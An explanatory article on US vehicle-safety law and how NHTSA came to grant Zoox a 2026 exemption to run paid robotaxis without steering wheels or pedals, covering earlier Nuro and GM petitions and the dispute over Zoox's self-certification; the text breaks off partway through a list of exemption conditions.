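# The 2026 US exemption that lets Zoox charge fares in a robotaxi with no steering wheel

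## Federal safety standards and the two kinds of exemption

On 29 July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets and enforces US vehicle safety standards, approved a temporary exemption that lets Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, run a commercial robotaxi service with vehicles that have no steering wheel or pedals. The agency announced the approval the next day, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). The exemption, which NHTSA (2026) published in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices, covers parts of eight federal safety standards from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. Zoox may put up to 2,500 of the vehicles into service each year, but it can charge fares only once it has state and local approval, as Funk noted in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without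 steering wheels* (2026).

Zoox's vehicle is a purpose-built robotaxi rather than an ordinary car converted with sensors and computers. It is electric, with four inward-facing seats in two rows and nothing in the cabin for a driver. Roy (2026), in *Exclusive-Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*, gave its top speed as 75 mph. Zoox owns and runs the fleet and cannot sell the vehicles to the public. Amazon paid $1.2 billion for the company, which began offering free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco in 2025.

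Most robotaxis on American roads are converted from conventional cars, and their operators never had to ask NHTSA for an exemption. Zoox had to request one, and it had to offer its early rides for free. Both requirements follow from how the United States regulates vehicles.

### Standards, self-certification and recalls

The basic statute is the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (the Safety Act), now part of Title 49 of the U.S. Code. In it, Congress instructed the Secretary of Transportation to write safety standards for motor vehicles, a task the Secretary has delegated to NHTSA. Under the Act, each standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and "be stated in objective terms".

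NHTSA has used this power to write the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). They cover avoiding crashes, protecting people during them and helping people survive afterwards, with detailed requirements for parts such as brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts, airbags and steering columns. NHTSA credits the standards with saving 865,706 lives between 1968 and 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026).

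Under the U.S. Code, nobody may manufacture for sale, sell, import or introduce into interstate commerce a new vehicle unless it meets every applicable standard and carries a certification that it does. The manufacturer, not NHTSA, issues the certification by fixing a permanent label to the vehicle, without needing government approval first. The main legal safeguard in this system, known as self-certification, is the Code's ban on certifying a vehicle when the company, "in exercising reasonable care", has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect.

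The government does most of its enforcement after vehicles are on the road. NHTSA learns of possible problems from manufacturers, owners, dealers and the police, and since 2021 it has also required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. It can then open an investigation, which generally takes 4 to 18 months, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the investigation finds a safety defect or a violation of a standard, NHTSA can require a recall, in which the manufacturer must remedy the problem in all affected vehicles.

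The existing federal standards govern equipment such as brakes, lamps, glass and airbags, but none of them measures how well a car drives itself. NHTSA is only now working towards what its announcement of 30 July 2026, *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, calls the "first-ever AV [automated vehicle] performance standards".

A company can take an ordinary car, keep the steering wheel and pedals, and install an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together do the whole task of driving, at least within set limits. If the conversion leaves the required equipment in order, the car still meets every standard. The manufacturer can certify the car, and NHTSA does not have to approve the software before it drives. NCHRP's *Legal Landscape*, a study from a highway research programme of the National Academies,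 said that a compliant automated vehicle of conventional design faced "no specific federal legal barrier" to sale. *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley Austin's analysis of the July decisions, pointed out that most robotaxis and automated heavy trucks now on US roads comply fully with the standards and need no exemption.

The same law has the opposite effect on a vehicle without manual controls. NHTSA wrote many of its standards assuming a person would drive, and some of them require the equipment a driver uses. Standard No. 135, on light vehicle brakes, requires a brake pedal. The Zoox vehicle has none because no human will ever drive it, a reason NHTSA recorded in its Federal Register request for public comment, *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption*. Without a pedal, the company cannot truthfully certify that the vehicle meets the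 standard, however well its brakes work. The other seven standards in Zoox's application concern windshield defrosting, windshield wiping, lamps, rear visibility, interior impact protection, glazing and crash protection.

As a result, a manufacturer needs federal permission to leave out the pedal but not to replace the driver with software. Under the standards, a converted car with mediocre software may operate until NHTSA finds a defect and orders a recall, while a purpose-built car with very good software may not go into service at all. An exemption partly corrects this imbalance, almost by accident, because NHTSA can attach terms to it, including limits on how and where the vehicle operates. This gives the agency some control over the driving system, which it does not have when a car simply complies with the standards.

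### Federal, state and local powers

An exemption from NHTSA removes only a federal obstacle. The federal government has traditionally regulated the vehicle, while the states regulate the driver and most of what happens on the road. *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, guidance that NHTSA issued in 2017, lists the responsibilities of each. NHTSA writes and enforces the vehicle standards, manages recalls and informs the public about vehicle safety. States license human drivers, register vehicles, make and enforce traffic law, regulate insurance and liability, and carry out safety inspections if they choose to. State and local governments also decide who may carry paying passengers, so Zoox has to deal with regulators in Nevada and California as well as with NHTSA, as the trade publication Smart Cities Dive reported.

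Automation makes this division harder to apply. States test human drivers because driving skill belongs to the person, but when software drives, the skill is part of the vehicle, so both levels of government have some claim to regulate it. In its 2017 guidance, the Department of Transportation strongly encouraged states to leave the safety design and performance of automated driving systems to the department alone, and to consult NHTSA if they decided to regulate performance. It also urged them to look for old traffic laws that would hinder automated driving, such as the rule in some states that a driver must keep one hand on the steering wheel.

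That advice was not binding. The Congressional Research Service observed that states have since taken varied approaches, with limited guidance from NHTSA. A robotaxi company can therefore face quite different requirements for the same car in neighboring states.

### The commercial and the demonstration exemption

Two exceptions to the general ban on non-compliant vehicles matter for robotaxis. The commercial exemption comes from section 30113 of Title 49, and NHTSA administers it under regulations known as Part 555. The demonstration exemption comes from section 30114(a), and NHTSA runs it for automated vehicles through its Automated Vehicle Exemption Program. NHTSA calls these "General" and "Special" exemptions. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), published in the Federal Register on the day the Zoox exemption took effect, compares the two.

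Zoox has held both kinds of exemption. NHTSA (2025) granted it a demonstration exemption in a letter dated 4 August 2025.

| | Commercial exemption | Demonstration exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Selling a vehicle that does not meet every standard, or deploying it commercially | Research, investigations, demonstrations, training, competitive racing, show or display |
| Procedure | Application, notice in the Federal Register, published decision with reasons | Application, follow-up questions from NHTSA, decision by letter |
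| Public comment | Compulsory | Not required |
| Number of vehicles | Up to 2,500 in any 12 months on three of the four legal grounds | No number in the statute; Zoox's 2025 letter covered only the vehicles on an attached list |
| Duration | Up to two years, or three in cases of economic hardship; renewable | No period in the statute; one year in Zoox's 2025 letter |
| Fares | Allowed, subject to state and local law | Not allowed under Zoox's 2025 letter |

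The two exemptions also differ in scope. A commercial exemption covers particular standards, or parts of them, and the vehicle must still meet every other requirement. The manufacturer must also attach a permanent label to the vehicle that names or describes the exempted standards. A demonstration exemption releases the vehicle from the general ban itself, on whatever terms NHTSA considers necessary for the demonstration or research.

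The demonstration route is much quicker. Zoox applied for its demonstration exemption on 5 June 2025 and received it 60 days later. It applied for the commercial exemption on 22 August 2025, and NHTSA approved it on 29 July 2026, about eleven months later. The public comment period, which opened in March 2026 and drew 120 comments, took up only 30 days of that time. NHTSA has said that applications for automated vehicles have needed extensive follow-up with the applicant, and that it had struggled to write one fixed set of conditions for the whole life of a vehicle whose software keeps changing.

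Until 2025, vehicles made in the United States could not get the quicker kind of exemption, because NHTSA's regulations under section 30114(a) covered only imports. The statute itself makes no distinction by country of origin. Between 2016 and 2025 the agency exempted more than 460 imported automated vehicles under this section, for projects in 31 states. On 24 April 2025 NHTSA said it would accept applications for vehicles made in the United States, and Zoox applied six weeks later.

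A condition of the demonstration letter barred Zoox from carrying passengers in exchange for "revenue-generating fares". NHTSA extended the ban to delivery fees, even where a company includes them in a subscription or in the price of the goods. Section 30114(a) does not mention fares, but the condition fits the purposes Congress listed there, because a service that charges the public every day, with no end date, is hard to describe as a demonstration.

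The commercial exemption in Section 30113 is written in terms of selling vehicles, but Zoox does not intend to sell any. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* interprets "sale of the vehicle" to include commercial deployment, such as carrying paying passengers. Under this reading, a company that keeps its whole fleet can apply for a commercial exemption, but its vehicles also count towards the annual limit of 2,500. NHTSA says the guidance does not have the force of law, so the interpretation is valid only if the wording of the statute supports it.

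The two-year period limits only how long a company may manufacture exempt vehicles. Vehicles built during that period do not have to leave the road when it ends, but they remain subject to the exemption's terms for as long as they exist. If the manufacturer files a proper renewal application at least 60 days before the period ends, the existing exemption continues until NHTSA decides on the new one. NHTSA can modify or terminate an exemption that no longer serves the public interest and the aims of the Safety Act, or that the applicant obtained with false or misleading information. Any interested person may petition NHTSA to do so.

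### The four grounds for a commercial exemption

To grant a commercial exemption NHTSA must first find that it is consistent with the public interest and with the Safety Act. It must also find that the application meets at least one of four grounds, which the U.S. Code sets out as follows:

1. Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply. Only a company that made no more than 10,000 vehicles in its most recent year of production can use this ground.
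2. The exemption would make it easier to develop a new safety feature, or to evaluate one in the field, and the feature is at least as safe as the standard requires.
3. The exemption would make it easier to develop or evaluate a low-emission vehicle, and would not unreasonably lower that vehicle's safety.
4. Compliance would prevent the manufacturer from selling a vehicle whose overall safety level is at least equal to that of vehicles without an exemption.

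Zoox applied on the fourth ground, the equal-safety test, and NHTSA granted the exemption on that basis. According to NHTSA, applicants with automated vehicles have typically relied on one or more of the last three grounds. A company in Zoox's position might also have considered the low-emission ground, since an electric car could plausibly qualify and the law allows some loss of safety there as long as it is not unreasonable. But that ground exists to help with development and field evaluation, while the equal-safety ground is for putting a finished product on the market, which better describes a taxi service.

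An applicant who relies on a new safety feature has to show that the feature matches the particular standard it departs from. The equal-safety test instead compares the overall safety of whole vehicles, so a manufacturer may concede that its car falls short of a standard in one respect and argue that it makes up the difference elsewhere. The applicant must tell NHTSA how the vehicle departs from each standard, report any tests in which it failed to meet one, and list the safety features it has that the standards do not require. The applicant must then provide a detailed analysis of why the vehicle as a whole is at least as safe as one that complies.

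Congress did not define "overall safety level", and the statute has no formula for weighing a loss of safety in one area against a gain in another. This gives NHTSA considerable discretion and leaves applicants room to argue about how to weigh the trade-offs.

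## Earlier applications by Nuro, General Motors and Robomart

Before Zoox, NHTSA had granted only one commercial exemption for an automated vehicle, to the delivery company Nuro in February 2020. General Motors applied for exemptions in 2018 and 2022 for passenger vehicles without manual controls, but never received a decision on either application. Nuro's request was much easier to grant because its vehicle carried no people and had to meet only one federal standard.

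### Nuro's delivery vehicle

Nuro petitioned NHTSA on 23 October 2018. Its vehicle, the R2X (later called the R2), is a small electric van for groceries and other goods. It has a top speed of 25 mph and no seats or driving controls. Nuro planned to keep the vehicles and make deliveries for local shops.

In US law the R2X is a "low-speed vehicle", a class NHTSA created in 1998 for the golf-cart-sized electric vehicles then appearing on public roads. These vehicles have four wheels, a top speed between 20 and 25 mph, and a maximum loaded weight below 3,000 pounds. NHTSA expected them to stay mostly in planned communities and on golf courses, so it wrote one short standard for them, No. 500, instead of applying the full set of safety standards. Standard No. 500 requires equipment such as lamps, mirrors, a windshield and a backup camera, but not a steering wheel or pedals, so Nuro needed no permission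 to leave out the driver's controls.

Nuro's R2X needed exemptions from three requirements, and NHTSA explained in *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020) why each served no purpose on this vehicle. Mirrors help a human driver see, but the R2X uses cameras and other sensors, and mirrors that stick out can hit people. The windshield rules protect occupants from injury and give the driver a clear view, but the R2X has neither occupants nor a driver. The backup camera's image must disappear soon after a vehicle leaves reverse to avoid distracting the driver, but an automated system may benefit from a constant rear view. NHTSA also waived parts of the camera test that nobody could perform on a vehicle of this design.

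The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that Nuro had not shown its driving system would react as well as a human using mirrors. NHTSA replied that the statute requires a relative judgment, so it compared the R2X with an almost identical version that had mirrors, a proper windshield and a compliant camera. Both versions would use the same driving system, so its quality did not affect the comparison. This is a reasonable reading of the statute, but it meant NHTSA exempted a driverless vehicle for public roads without judging how well it drove. The agency said it might treat driving skill as relevant if a vehicle needed exemptions from many more requirements.

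Nuro applied for an exemption on the low-emission ground. NHTSA accepted that ground and found that the vehicle also passed the equal-safety test. The exemption ran from 11 February 2020 to 10 February 2022 and allowed up to 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months, or 5,000 in total.

NHTSA dealt with the driving system through the conditions instead. Nuro and a carmakers' trade group had asked for narrow reporting duties, but the agency imposed broad ones that lasted for the life of each vehicle:

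- Nuro had to report any crash within 24 hours, then supply crash data and a detailed timeline of the 30 seconds before it.
- Every 90 days it had to report mileage, software changes, traffic violations, encounters with police and every occasion on which a remote operator took over.
- It had to be able to stop the whole fleet on command. After a cybersecurity incident that could affect safety, it had to halt operations and get NHTSA's approval before restarting.
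- It had to keep ownership and control of the vehicles, obey state and local law, and run a hotline for safety concerns.

Nuro planned to start public testing in Houston within weeks, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Grants Low-Speed Driverless Delivery Vehicle Safety Exemption* (2020). In April 2021, Nuro began delivering Domino's pizzas there with the R2.

### General Motors' 2018 petition

GM had applied in January 2018, nine months before Nuro. It wanted to build a version of its Chevrolet Bolt electric car with no steering wheel, gear selector or pedals, and run it in a ride-hailing fleet that GM would control. The cars would stay in areas GM had mapped, with limits on their speed and the weather they could drive in. GM asked for up to 2,500 cars a year for two years, the same annual number as Nuro, but it needed exemptions from parts of 16 standards.

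GM argued that "exemption" was a misleading word for what it wanted, because the car would achieve the purpose of each standard by other means. A warning about low tire pressure, for example, would go to the driving system and to GM instead of a dashboard. The official tests for brakes and stability control were a harder problem because they are written for a car with pedals and a steering wheel. GM proposed to fit manual controls to special test cars and use the results to certify the cars without them.

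NHTSA's *General Motors, LLC—Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption* (2019) called the petition "an important case of first impression". For the first time in an exemption case, the agency would have to compare a car in which software made every driving decision with one in which a human made almost all of them. It published the notice, with a long list of questions for the public, on 19 March 2019, about 14 months after GM applied. It published *Nuro, Inc.; Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption for an Electric Vehicle* (2019) the same day. The agency answered Nuro eleven months later, while GM was still waiting for a decision.

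GM withdrew the petition in late 2020, according to NADA, the car dealers' association. NHTSA had held it for almost three years without deciding it. By then, according to Just Auto's *Cruise to seek US regulatory approval for hands free driving*, GM's majority-owned self-driving company, Cruise, planned to drop the request for the Bolt-based car and seek approval for a shuttle called the Origin.

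### The Origin and the collapse of Cruise

Cruise had unveiled the Origin in January 2020. It closely resembled Zoox's vehicle, with two rows of seats facing each other, sliding doors and no manual controls. GM petitioned for an exemption for the Origin on 17 February 2022. The petition again covered 2,500 vehicles a year over two years, but this time it relied on the low-emission and equal-safety grounds.

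The petition covered nine standards. That number had fallen to six by the time NHTSA published its notice in July 2022, because a new rule on protecting occupants of automated vehicles had made exemptions for the steering column and the driver's seat unnecessary. Zoox's exemption also covers five of those six standards, on wipers, lamps, rear visibility, interior impacts and crash protection. Ford filed a parallel petition for a self-driving hybrid, and NHTSA opened both for comment at the same time.

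In its questions about the Origin, the agency went beyond vehicle safety and asked whether it should require GM to report on energy use, jobs, wheelchair access and service to poorer neighborhoods. It also suggested it might limit where and how the vehicles operated, then relax those limits if the vehicles performed well. The agency used this idea four years later in the Operational Authorizations attached to Zoox's exemption.

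NHTSA had still not decided on GM's application after 29 months, when GM put the Origin on hold indefinitely on 23 July 2024. Shepardson (2024) reported in *GM slams brakes on self-driving vehicle without steering wheel* that Cruise would work on the next Chevrolet Bolt instead. A GM spokesperson told Reuters that the change offered "a more cost-effective and scalable option". In a letter to shareholders that day, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, also cited the regulatory uncertainty created by the Origin's unusual design.

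In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company stopped driverless operations nationwide. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

These events had little to do with the petition. The robotaxi in the crash was a converted Bolt with a steering wheel, which needed no exemption, so a quicker decision on the Origin would not have prevented the crash. The crash cannot explain why NHTSA made no decision in the first 20 months, but it probably helps explain the following nine, when NHTSA was investigating Cruise's cars and the company had no driverless service that could use an Origin. A grant in 2023 would have let GM start building the vehicles, but it would not have restored the California permits.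 Cruise is now defunct and never received the exemption, as Levin noted in *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides*.

### Robomart's pending application

Robomart, a delivery start-up, has asked for an exemption much more like Nuro's. Its application covers a low-speed, self-driving vehicle with no human driver on board and concerns several requirements of Standard No. 500. When NHTSA announced the Zoox decision on 30 July 2026, it said it was still evaluating Robomart's application and would ask for public comment after its initial review.

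The public learned of Robomart's request earlier in the process than it would have under NHTSA's 2018 practice. GM's first petition waited 14 months for a notice in the Federal Register. NHTSA has revised its review procedure since 2025 and now numbers each application and publishes a notice when it arrives, according to its guidance for applicants. If Robomart's vehicle, like Nuro's, carries no people, NHTSA could reuse much of its reasoning from the Nuro case.

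Another applicant, HOLON, is developing a driverless shuttle. NHTSA first sought comment on HOLON's application in November 2024 and later reopened the comment period until 29 October 2025. Zoox applied in August 2025 but received its exemption first.

### Why a passenger vehicle is harder to exempt

NHTSA could justify exempting Nuro from the windshield requirement in a few lines because nobody sat behind the glass. Zoox's exemption also covers glazing, but Zoox could not use the same argument because its vehicle has four seats. Similarly, for the standards on interior impacts and crash protection, an applicant has to show that people inside will be about as safe without the missing feature, or that something else makes up for it. Some of these features matter little when no one on board is driving, which was GM's argument for leaving sun visors out of the Origin. Others, such as the seat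 belt warning, protect passengers whoever drives, and GM had to propose a substitute warning triggered by the buttons that start and stop a ride.

Higher speed and weight also increase the harm a crash could do to people inside and outside the vehicle. Zoox's vehicle can reach 75 mph, three times the limit for Nuro's, and tripling a vehicle's speed multiplies its kinetic energy by nine. The Origin's maximum loaded weight was about 8,000 pounds, more than two and a half times the limit for the low-speed class. When NHTSA asked whether Nuro's conditions would suit the Origin, it noted that GM's request covered a passenger vehicle with no 25 mph limit and would probably need additional terms.

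The equal-safety test also requires a harder comparison for passenger robotaxis. Standard No. 500 requires no controls, so a compliant R2X could still be driverless, and NHTSA could leave the driving system out of its analysis. A compliant passenger car must have a brake pedal, which a human usually operates. If NHTSA compares a purpose-built robotaxi with an ordinary human-driven car, it has to decide whether the software drives at least as well as a person.

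It could instead choose a converted robotaxi as the comparison, since a car with pedals may also drive itself. The driving systems would then not affect the comparison, as in Nuro's case, and the remaining question would be what safety is lost when no one on board can take over. GM argued in 2018 that without controls, passengers cannot interfere with the driving, on purpose or by accident. This is plausible for a taxi whose passengers are not expected to drive, but it depends on the system being able to bring the car to a safe stop when something fails.

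### In what sense Zoox is first

News reports and companies have described Zoox's exemption as a first in several ways, some of them too broad. In 2020 NHTSA described its exemption for Nuro's delivery vehicle as the first it had granted under section 30113 for an automated vehicle in commercial use. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) called Zoox's the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, which is right only if "car" excludes delivery vehicles.

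According to the law firm Sidley, Zoox's exemption is the second commercial exemption for an automated vehicle and the first for one that carries passengers. Unlike the first, which went to Nuro, it covers a standard that requires a manual driving control, the brake pedal. Nuro's vehicle had no brake pedal either, but no standard required it to have one. NHTSA had also announced Zoox's demonstration exemption of August 2025 as the first for American-built vehicles.

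The first vehicle to receive an exemption is not necessarily the first of its kind on the road. *NHTSA Opens Tesla Cybercab Safety Examination* (Gastelu, 2026) reports that Tesla certified its Cybercab, which also has no steering wheel or pedals, without seeking an exemption, and that NHTSA was examining that certification by September 2026.

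## The investigation of Zoox and its 2025 demonstration exemption

Zoox first tried to operate without an exemption, as Tesla later did with the Cybercab. In 2022 it certified that its vehicle met every federal safety standard. NHTSA doubted this, investigated for 29 months, and closed the case in August 2025 after giving Zoox a demonstration exemption. Zoox kept running vehicles on public roads during the investigation, and neither a court nor the agency ruled on whether the 2022 certification was valid.

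### Self-certification in 2022

Zoox showed its vehicle to the public in December 2020 and spent the next eighteen months testing it against the standards. The company attached a certification label on 30 June 2022 and announced the certification in July.

Jesse Levinson, Zoox's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Reuters that the company had spent extra time and money on a vehicle that needed no exemption so that it could "control our own destiny" and deploy at scale (Lee 2022). He said the factory in Fremont, California, could build tens of thousands of vehicles, far more than the 2,500 a year that an exemption normally allows. An exemption could also take years, as GM had found with its Bolt. Levinson acknowledged that self-certification was a higher bar and made Zoox liable for the vehicle's safety. Cruise had just applied for an exemption for the Origin, and a source close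 to the company told Reuters that Cruise considered this route more responsible.

NHTSA responded less than ten weeks later, on 6 September 2022, by sending Zoox a special order. This is a list of questions that a company must answer under oath, with fines of up to $24,423 a day for failing to respond fully or truthfully. Several of the 20 requests in NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc* show how badly the standards fit this vehicle. Federal regulations define a driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system", so NHTSA asked whether the vehicle had a driver and, if so, who or what it was. Because the vehicle can travel in either direction, the agency also asked how Zoox had decided which end was the front.

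NHTSA quoted a statement from Zoox's Twitter account that cars have windshield wipers so that rain does not block the view, and that "Zoox isn't a car so it doesn't have that issue". Standard No. 104 requires every vehicle it covers to have a power-driven wiping system. In its answer two months later, Zoox said it had classified the vehicle as a passenger car for certification.

### The legal dispute

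Zoox (2022) replied on 7 November in a letter from its general counsel, Christopher Nalevanko. The company said it had assessed 20 standards using NHTSA's published test procedures as written, and four more with minor adjustments. For another three, it had written its own procedures for applying the controls and left the rest of NHTSA's test unchanged. The dispute was mainly about requirements for equipment that a human driver uses.

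Zoox's case began with the Safety Act, which defines a safety standard as a minimum standard for *performance*. The company concluded that NHTSA should set what a vehicle must achieve and leave the design to the manufacturer. The Act also tells the agency to consider whether a standard is appropriate for the type of vehicle, and Zoox took this to mean that each requirement must answer an identified safety need. So when a standard could be read as requiring a manual control, the company had looked at the requirement's safety purpose and origins. On this approach, the purpose of a mirror requirement is to let a driver see behind the car, and a vehicle whose sensors cover every direction has met it in substance.

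Zoox then cited cases in which NHTSA had read old wording generously. In 1999 the agency accepted a hybrid car whose engine stopped and restarted automatically, although the design conflicted with the literal text of the transmission standard. In 2016 it decided that a rule about a brake being "depressed" did not require a driver's foot, because the vehicle could apply the brake itself. Zoox also relied on a December 2020 interpretation (NHTSA, 2020) that allows a manufacturer acting in good faith and with reasonable care to certify a vehicle even if the agency cannot run its own test on the design.

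NHTSA drew the opposite conclusion from the same 2020 interpretation. In the special order, it pointed out that the interpretation specifically stated that a manufacturer could not certify a vehicle without a brake pedal to the brake standard. Zoox knew this, because it had filed a public comment disagreeing with the interpretation in January 2021, seventeen months before it certified its vehicle. NHTSA also cited its March 2022 rule on protecting occupants of automated vehicles. That rule removed some obstacles to cars without manual controls, but the agency had noted in it that unless other standards changed, a company would probably still need an exemption to build and sell a vehicle driven only by software.

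Zoox had a good safety argument, since a foot pedal does nothing in a car where nobody will press it. Its argument about the text was weaker. The 2020 interpretation covers how a manufacturer shows that a vehicle performs as required when the official test does not work, and a missing pedal is not a testing problem. In the 1999 and 2016 cases, NHTSA itself had adopted the flexible reading in a letter, whereas Zoox adopted its own reading of the brake standard after the agency had rejected it. If every manufacturer could decide that a requirement no longer served its purpose, few would apply for exemptions.

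NHTSA released the reply with Zoox's answers on individual standards largely blacked out, so outsiders could judge the company's general theory but not how it applied that theory to each disputed item.

### The inspection and the December 2024 report

On 3 March 2023, NHTSA opened an audit query, AQ23001, to examine the process and technical data behind Zoox's certification. The opening summary, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023), raised concerns that Zoox might have relied on test procedures it had developed "unilaterally" and might have decided for itself that some standards did not apply. At that point the investigation covered a single vehicle.

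In early 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave Zoox a permit to run the robotaxi on public roads, which Zoox obtained by self-certifying that the vehicle met federal standards, according to InsideEVs' *Feds Reviewing Self-Certified Zoox Robotaxi After Public Road Debut*. The state had in effect relied on a certification that the federal agency was still questioning.

Zoox kept building vehicles during the investigation. In the autumn of 2024, Levinson announced that the company would start rolling them out in San Francisco and Las Vegas within weeks. Michael Brooks, executive director of the Center for Auto Safety, called deployment on public roads "a violation of the Safety Act" and thought Zoox was openly challenging NHTSA "to call their bluff" (Hawkins, 2024, *Is Amazon's robotaxi company trying to sidestep federal safety laws?*).

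In 2024, three NHTSA employees inspected two robotaxis at a Zoox facility in Las Vegas with calipers, a ruler, scales and masking tape. That December, the agency sent Zoox a report of "apparent noncompliances" with eight standards. NHTSA did not publish the report, but The Washington Post obtained it from state regulators through public records requests. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the Post's story in March 2025 as *Robotaxis without a brake pedal or mirrors?* (2025).

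The inspectors noted that the vehicle lacked brake pedals, rearview mirrors, windshield wipers and defoggers. They did not count the missing steering wheel as a violation, because the 2022 rule change had dealt with it. Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law, said the findings did not necessarily mean the vehicle was unsafe and were unrelated to how well it drove in traffic.

The windshields were a more serious matter. The inspectors found that Zoox had not used the required type of glass, which could put people at risk in a crash. Zoox's argument about the missing driver does not obviously excuse this, since passengers sit behind the glass with or without a driver. Brooks called it "a big screwup" and wondered what other faults would show up only in a crash test. In its statement to the Post, Zoox stood by its certification and said its recent discussions with NHTSA were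 about mirrors, wipers, a defroster and a foot-operated brake pedal, but did not mention the glass.

The report also threatened Zoox's position with the states. California requires automated test vehicles to comply with the federal standards, and Wansley did not see how the state could let testing continue without a federal exemption. The California DMV answered that the federal review was still open. On 19 December 2024, the same month as the inspection report, Zoox had told another California regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, that the robotaxi was "certified to all applicable" federal standards. The statement was literally true because Zoox had certified the vehicle, but it did not indicate that NHTSA disputed the certification.

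Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, said Zoox's strategy was to "get on the road ...". That is only partly fair, because Zoox did not hide its plan. It had told NHTSA in the spring of 2022 that it was going to certify the vehicle, and had invited the agency to inspect it. But Zoox went ahead knowing that the agency rejected its reading of the brake standard, and by March 2025 it had completed thousands of trips with employees and guests.

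### The April 2025 program expansion

At the start of 2025, neither NHTSA nor Zoox had a good option. NHTSA could have continued toward a recall, but that risked a long dispute over rules its own leaders wanted to modernize. Zoox could have applied for a commercial exemption, but the agency had never granted one for an automated passenger vehicle. A demonstration exemption was quicker, but NHTSA offered it only for imported vehicles, and Zoox builds its vehicles in California.

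This restriction was a historical accident. The wording that allows demonstration exemptions came from an older statute, in circumstances that led NHTSA to apply it only to vehicles made abroad. When Congress reorganized the law, it moved the wording to section 30114(a) without intending to change its substance, and NHTSA kept its procedures in its import regulations, Part 591.

NHTSA (2025) opened the program to US-built vehicles in a letter of 24 April 2025. In the letter, chief counsel Peter Simshauser described the old practice as a potential barrier to innovation. In *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Automated Vehicle Framework* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2025), Duffy presented the wider policy that included this change as a race with China.

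NHTSA made the change without first writing a new regulation. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a note by the law firm Sidley, pointed out that no specific regulation covered exemptions for domestic vehicles and that the agency was relying on the statute alone. NHTSA later explained in its letter to Zoox that section 30114(a) takes effect without regulations, so the agency could decide requests one at a time while it worked on permanent procedures. Another law firm, Crowell, noted that NHTSA had already proposed a similar route in January 2025 as part of a larger program for automated vehicles. The April letter made that route available immediately.

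Besides being faster, the demonstration exemption had another advantage for Zoox. It lifts the whole ban on non-compliant vehicles, so NHTSA did not have to rule on each standard or apply the equal-safety test. Zoox and NHTSA could therefore agree on what would happen to the vehicles without agreeing on what the standards meant.

### The request and the end of the investigation

Zoox applied on 5 June 2025. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), the company maintained that it had certified the vehicles "in good faith under a reasonable and logical reading" of the standards. It then set out NHTSA's position that a vehicle driven only by software still needs certain hand and foot controls, and aids to a driver's vision such as wipers and mirrors. Zoox said it was applying "in order to resolve this matter".

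The company also argued in a footnote that an exemption was unnecessary. NHTSA had already recognized that a vehicle does not need a driver's seat or some of the manual controls, which in Zoox's view made the remaining requirements ambiguous. Zoox argued that the agency could resolve the ambiguity by issuing a new interpretation, but acknowledged that NHTSA thought an exemption was the only available option.

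In its request, Zoox said it expected to keep running its existing robotaxis while NHTSA considered the application, and that it expected an exemption to fully resolve the concerns in the investigation. NHTSA granted the exemption on 4 August 2025, closed the investigation, AQ23001, the same day and announced both decisions on 6 August. By then the investigation covered 64 vehicles. The exemption applied to all of them except certain 2023 model-year vehicles, which Zoox had taken off public roads.

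In its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), NHTSA called Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying its vehicles when it could have sought an exemption. The agency said it was closing the case because of the new exemption. It did not decide whether the vehicles had violated any standard, and the inspectors' findings remained "apparent" noncompliances. The dispute did not lead to a recall; Zoox's 2025 recalls concerned its driving software.

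Several legal questions stayed open. One was whether Zoox had certified its vehicles unlawfully, which depends on whether the company, in exercising reasonable care, had reason to know that its certificate was false. Nobody ruled on Brooks's charge that Zoox had broken the law by using the vehicles on public roads before August 2025. A manufacturer can also still argue that a requirement written for human drivers does not apply to a car without one, because no court has reviewed NHTSA's opposing view in Zoox's case.

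In practice Zoox gave up its earlier position. On 14 August it wrote to the California Public Utilities Commission to update its statement of the previous December. The new letter no longer described the robotaxi as certified and relied on the federal exemption instead (Zoox, 2025). On 22 August, 18 days after the demonstration exemption was granted, Zoox applied for the commercial exemption. According to NHTSA's summary in the Federal Register, the application explained how the vehicle's design prevents Zoox from certifying compliance with parts of certain standards.

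### The terms of the exemption

Until August 2025, Zoox relied on its own certification to run its robotaxis. NHTSA then attached 28 conditions to the exemption, some of them partly or wholly secret because Zoox claimed commercial confidentiality.

The condition most relevant to the old dispute required Zoox to remove or cover every statement that the vehicles complied with all the standards. In their place, Zoox had to post notices inside and outside the vehicles saying they were exempt from some standards. It also had to tell passengers before they boarded that they were taking part in a demonstration.

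Other conditions governed daily operation:

- **Places and speeds.** The vehicles could use only approved routes and areas, at no more than 25 mph in San Francisco, 40 mph in Foster City and 45 mph in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas.
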